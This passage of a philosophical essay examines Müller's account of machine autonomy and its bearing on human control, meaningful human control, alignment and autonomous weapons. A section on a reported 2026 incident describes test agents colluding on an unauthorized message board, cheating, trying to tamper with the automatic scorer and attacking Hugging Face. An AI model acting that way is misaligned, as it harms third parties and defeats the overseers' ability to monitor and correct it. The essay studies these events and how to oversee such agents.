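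None of these studies tests whether better interaction outweighs less control. A test would require varying how much input a robot actually gets and comparing how many jobs succeed, how much harm the robot does and how much effort the people involved must make.

### Control without steering

Müller calls for overcoming the wish to control, but he still wants some control. Gomila and Müller write that more autonomy in the interaction between people and machines requires "some kind of 'moral control'", which they describe as an attempt to guarantee that the interaction doesn't turn against the human. They suggest working towards it by modelling moral emotions in the machine. This would be control over outcomes that the maker builds in, rather than control that a user exercises by giving orders. They say little about what would count as success.

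A much fuller account came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2012, the year of Müller's paper, the US Department of Defense required such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this arguably the first official reference to human control. Campaigners later demanded "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it.

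They call the first one tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings, across a range of possible situations, including ones that never occur. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals. The operator who changes her mind about the chairs applies the same sort of test to her robot.

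The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can understand both its capabilities and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. This condition can fail even when nobody means harm. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The storeroom robot could also fail the condition if its maker knows that it pursues floor space but its operator believes that it recognises valuables.

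On this account, a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is not in meaningful control, even though the system waits for her input, while a system that works for hours without input can be under control if it satisfies both conditions. High autonomy is therefore compatible with control. This contradicts Müller's conclusion but not his definition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean something else by control.

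They also reverse who has to understand whom. In Müller's theory, the human reads the machine's goals and adjusts to them, whereas tracking requires the machine to respond to the human's reasons. I can read the bullish walker's goals perfectly while he ignores me. Müller would count this as good interaction, but I would have no control over the walker in their sense.

On their account, meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon and is therefore to blame. The account also leaves open whose reasons count. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a passenger who wants a self-driving car to get him home in time for a football match. The car should take account of this, but also of his safety and the traffic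 laws. Kozlovski's main objection is that weighing all the reasons may still not identify one best action, in which case tracking them doesn't settle what the system should do.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track her longer-term ones. For example, an AI assistant might schedule every meeting its user asks for and fill the month she had set aside to write a book.

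This account also leaves a role for steering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to take steps to prevent unwanted outcomes, and in many cases that will mean someone who is ready to intervene. They also require that a system's responsiveness be verifiable, which is very demanding in an open environment because testers can't cover situations they haven't thought of.

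## What the argument means for controlling advanced AI

Müller's 2012 paper doesn't discuss machines that are more intelligent than people. He has since written a good deal about them, and he still uses the paper's notion of autonomy. In his 2020 survey entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, he separates it from a stronger notion that philosophers treat as the basis of responsibility and personhood. The weaker notion is "relative and gradual", and a system such as a delivery robot can have a good deal of this technical autonomy without raising any question of responsibility.

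Müller cites the 2012 paper for the weaker notion but words it differently. In 2012 he measured autonomy by the absence of input. In the encyclopedia he calls a system autonomous "with respect to human control" and adds that autonomy concerns a power relation. If control means the power to intervene, the learner driver whose instructor never touches the second brake is fully autonomous on the old wording but much less so on the new one. The new wording also makes it true by definition that more autonomy means less control, in a stronger sense than the 2012 definition could support.

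In his 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller added that higher autonomy brings higher risk but is needed for larger productivity gains, so development moves towards higher risk. He concludes that the issue is mainly one of risk and misuse.

In 2012, Müller saw better interaction as the compensation for losing control, and autonomy seemed to reduce performance somewhat. In 2026, he describes people as gaining performance in return for control, and no longer includes interaction among the gains. In the revised entry, he even treats people's readiness to see minds in machines, which he had counted as an asset, as something that can deceive them.

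Müller also no longer claims that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He predicts where development will go, and he could be right even if the drawbacks are greater. A company that deploys an autonomous agent keeps most of the productivity gains, while some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

### The control problem

In the 2020 entry, Müller distinguishes a narrow and a wide version of the control problem. The narrow version is how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent, or more intelligent than they are. The wide version is how they can make sure that such a system turns out well by human standards. King Midas, who was ruined by getting exactly what he asked for, is an example of the wide problem.

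By 2026 Müller thinks that "mere humans" would find it very difficult to control a superintelligent system after its release, even one that only answered questions. That is why most of the discussion concerns alignment, which means making the system's values fit human values during its design. If the values fit and remain stable, nobody needs to control it further. But someone first has to settle what values are, which ones to choose and how a machine could recognise them.

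The 2012 argument fits the first half of this picture, since it implies that control by input will shrink as machines move into environments that nobody can specify. Superintelligence adds a different reason for the same result, which is that the person giving the instructions is less capable than the machine. If a beginner dictates every move to a chess grandmaster, the grandmaster will play like a beginner, even though the rules specify the game completely. Control by input would therefore fail in a closed environment too.

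The 2012 argument gives no reason to expect the machine's goals to be acceptable, since flexibility helps a system reach whatever goals it has. Alignment is meant to make those goals acceptable, and it still allows a high degree of autonomy, because a maker who gives a system good values needn't determine what it does in any particular situation. However, the outcome depends more on whether those values are right when people exercise less control over the system.

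The requirement that values remain stable is harder to reconcile with Müller's view, because he treats setting one's own goals as a further degree of autonomy. A system with that ability might revise the values its designers gave it, unless it revises only its lesser goals and judges them by a fixed highest goal. In that case, the designers would have to get the highest goal right in advance, for situations they can't foresee.

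### Would a cleverer machine have better goals?

One way out would be to show that a sufficiently intelligent machine would question bad goals by itself. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, defend something close to this. They examine an argument that AI could cause human extinction, which they reconstruct from two premises:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
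2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)

They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence like ours but greater, and people can reflect on and change their goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. A foot soldier needs instrumental intelligence to carry out an order. The army's general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

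If the premises use different notions, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon then try using one notion throughout. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a program capable of these thoughts could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

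Müller's 2012 paper defines intelligence as success in pursuing one's goals, which matches the instrumental definition, though Müller and Cannon don't discuss that paper or make this comparison. Müller's 2012 account of goal-setting also fits the instrumental view. He held that people revise their goals by judging them against higher-order goals, and Müller and Cannon attribute nearly the same idea to the instrumental view, on which choosing between goals always requires a superior goal. So on their reading of the second premise, the machine that Müller called intelligent in 2012 could have any goals at all.

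The 2012 machine differs from a foot soldier, however, because it has to make use of surroundings and other agents that nobody described to it. It must therefore be able to look beyond the problem as its maker framed it. Müller and Cannon suggest there may be a continuum between strictly instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals. The machine would be somewhere in the middle. It can find means its makers never thought of, but nothing in the definition ensures that it will question its goals.

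Their case for reflection also has a gap, because a machine could consider a goal without adopting it. The Go program might fully understand why people prefer an honest win to a bribe and still offer the bribe, because the honest policy is worse for its present goals. Müller and Cannon discuss the related possibility that a machine might have moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They reply that this assumption would need its own defence, and that anyone who made it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That reply may repair the logic of the debate, but it does not reduce the danger.

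They conclude cautiously that there is no sound argument for this risk *as yet*. They think highly capable instrumental AI could still cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that in that case the control problem "takes a very different shape", but they don't describe that shape. If we read this alongside the 2012 paper, the problem would be how to let a machine choose its own means in unforeseen conditions while people keep control of the ends and rule out some of the means.

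### Killer robots

Müller's most developed case for reducing human input concerns weapons. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller, 2016) considers systems that select and attack targets without a human operator intervening. Some have existed for decades. One German system that protects tanks from incoming fire reacts in under 400 milliseconds, which leaves no time to consult anyone. On American ships, the commander lets the Phalanx gun fire freely only when fast-flying objects in the area are almost certainly hostile.

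Müller uses the 2012 definition to argue against a ban on autonomous weapons. Since autonomy is relational and comes in degrees, he thinks it would be very hard to write clear criteria for which weapons a ban covers. He would rather have governments set reliability standards and hold manufacturers and soldiers to them.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, explain how demanding those standards should be. They argue that non-combatants must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots than from an all-human army, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A robot that is only slightly safer than human soldiers is therefore not good enough if engineers could build a safer one.

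Simpson and Müller think the distribution of risk matters as well as the number of deaths. They take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, so that group suffers 10 of the 11 deaths. Simpson and Müller find the second policy objectionable even though it saves more lives. They think killer robots could avoid this objection because they would remove the risk to one side's soldiers and reduce it for the other side's non-combatants, so both groups would gain, though unequally.

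This gives Müller the common scale he lacked in 2012, when he claimed that better interaction outweighed the loss of control. The argument does not depend on anyone enjoying interaction with killer robots.

But the comparison holds only within a given war. If robots halved non-combatants' risk in each war but made wars three times as frequent, non-combatants' total risk would rise by 50%. Müller accepts that such weapons make war more likely in the short run but sees no reason to expect this in the long run. Simpson and Müller call a version of the objection serious, and they claim that their two conditions are necessary for just use, but not that they are sufficient.

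They also conjecture that their approach stops applying once a system can decide on its own ends, because its engineers and operators may then lose the influence that makes them responsible for what it does. That ability may be only one more degree of autonomy, as Müller held in 2012, but here it marks the point beyond which people perhaps can't answer for a machine.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

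In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board and helped one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

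In 2012 Müller wrote that autonomy would improve the ability of humans "(and other agents)" to interact with a system. His mention of other agents turned out to be important, because these agents interacted very effectively with one another while the people responsible for them got none of the benefit. His relational definition describes this change well, since the agents became more autonomous from OpenAI but less autonomous from each other as much of their input came to be from other agents.

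The incident also shows how hard it can be to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave OpenAI's earlier account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Greenblatt found that some did want solutions, but that the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. An outside observer would have seen a break-in either way, and would also have had to guess that the agents wrongly feared the scorer would fail them if it could see that they had cheated.

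The investigators got further because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. People passing in a corridor can't read each other's reasoning, so the transcripts offer a way of understanding machines that Müller's theory of interaction left out. But this method required specialists with privileged access, working after the event, rather than the everyday social skill he was counting on. The agents seemed only rarely to want to deceive humans, so their goals were hard to read even without much effort to hide them from people.

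Müller could fairly object that nobody was interacting with these agents, so his proposal was never tried. This was also a single incident in an unusual setting, a test of hacking ability. But people delegate work to autonomous agents largely to avoid having to attend to them. If dealing with 1,200 agents as partners takes as much attention as steering them, much of the productivity gain disappears.

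The risk test from the weapons debate gives a clearer answer, although Simpson and Müller did not design it for this purpose. Non-combatants may accept a killer robot because the alternative is a more dangerous human army. Hugging Face had no such reason to accept OpenAI's test. It hadn't consented to the attack, which added to whatever risk the company already faced from human hackers. Simpson and Müller imagine a world in which only Toads have cars and everyone else walks. Hugging Face was in much the same position as those pedestrians, who bear a new risk for somebody else's convenience.

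### Limiting agency

One response is to build or run systems with less agency. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, divide agency into three properties. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, and goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying to reach a goal after its first attempts fail.

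Only independent operation closely resembles Müller's autonomy. Separating it from persistence and rigidity is useful because a system could then work for hours without input and still give up a plan easily when somebody objects. Boddy and Joseph suggest roughly this combination for research assistants. For critical infrastructure, they would keep independence and rigidity low but persistence high, for reliability.

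They propose to measure and adjust these properties inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. A simple classifier would estimate from *h* how persistent the model is. A controller would then replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a pattern of numbers associated with persistence and α sets the direction and size of the change, and adjust α until the estimate reached a chosen target between −1 and 1. Regulators could then require tests, set limits for particular industries and impose a ceiling on every system, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

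If Boddy and Joseph's proposal worked, it would answer Müller's complaint that autonomy is too vague to regulate, but they acknowledge that it still needs testing. It builds on work that adjusted a model's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Persistence over several days of work may be much harder to locate in a model than a guess about a user's age.

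They also treat agency as independent of intelligence, while Müller called autonomy the crucial feature of intelligence in real-world environments. The two views are compatible if a capable system can have abilities without using them. But when a task requires independence, a system that holds back will do it worse or not at all, so a company that wants the task done will have a reason to give the system more agency.

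Limits on individual agents may not limit a group of them. During the July incident, one agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Work toward the goal continued after the first agent stopped, so a cap on either agent's persistence might have made little difference.

### Keeping the agency and adding oversight

The opposite response is to let the system keep its agency and try to make it use that agency well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The company writes that such models can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but that their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions.

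A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why. If each step carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action, a task of 100 steps has about a 1% chance of including at least one. For a task of 10,000 steps, the chance rises to about 63%, even though the system is no worse at any single step.

During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured and paused access to the model. It then built new tests from those failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

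This approach relies on the model's own judgment for most decisions and on people to catch what goes wrong. It keeps the benefits Müller expects from autonomy without depending on alignment alone. Its weakness is the one he identified in scripts, since a test built from a past failure covers only a situation somebody has already thought of. Learning from failures in limited use is reasonable when the failures are small and reversible, but it offers little protection against a first failure that is very large.

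Monitoring can help with failures that nobody predicted, because it restores people's power to stop a system without requiring them to steer it. But they have to notice the problem in time. According to Greenblatt, more than 50 agents had posted on the unsanctioned message board within a few hours of its first message.
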